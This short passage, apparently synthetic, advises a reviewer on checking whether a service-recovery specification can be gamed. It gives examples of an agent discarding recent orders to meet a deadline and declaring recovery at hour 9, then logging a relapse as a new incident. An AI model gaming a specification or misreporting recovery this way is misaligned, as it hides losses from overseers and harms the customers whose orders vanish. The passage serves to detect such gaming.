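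The reviewer can test whether the specification limits how long an overrun lasts by making every overrun ten times as long and checking the specification again. If the verdict can't change, there is no limit. Losses can also shift to things the specification doesn't measure. An agent might finish in time by discarding the latest orders, or declare the service recovered at hour 9 and start a new incident when the service fails again at hour 10. The reviewer should check for other kinds of loss and count a relapse as part of the original recovery.
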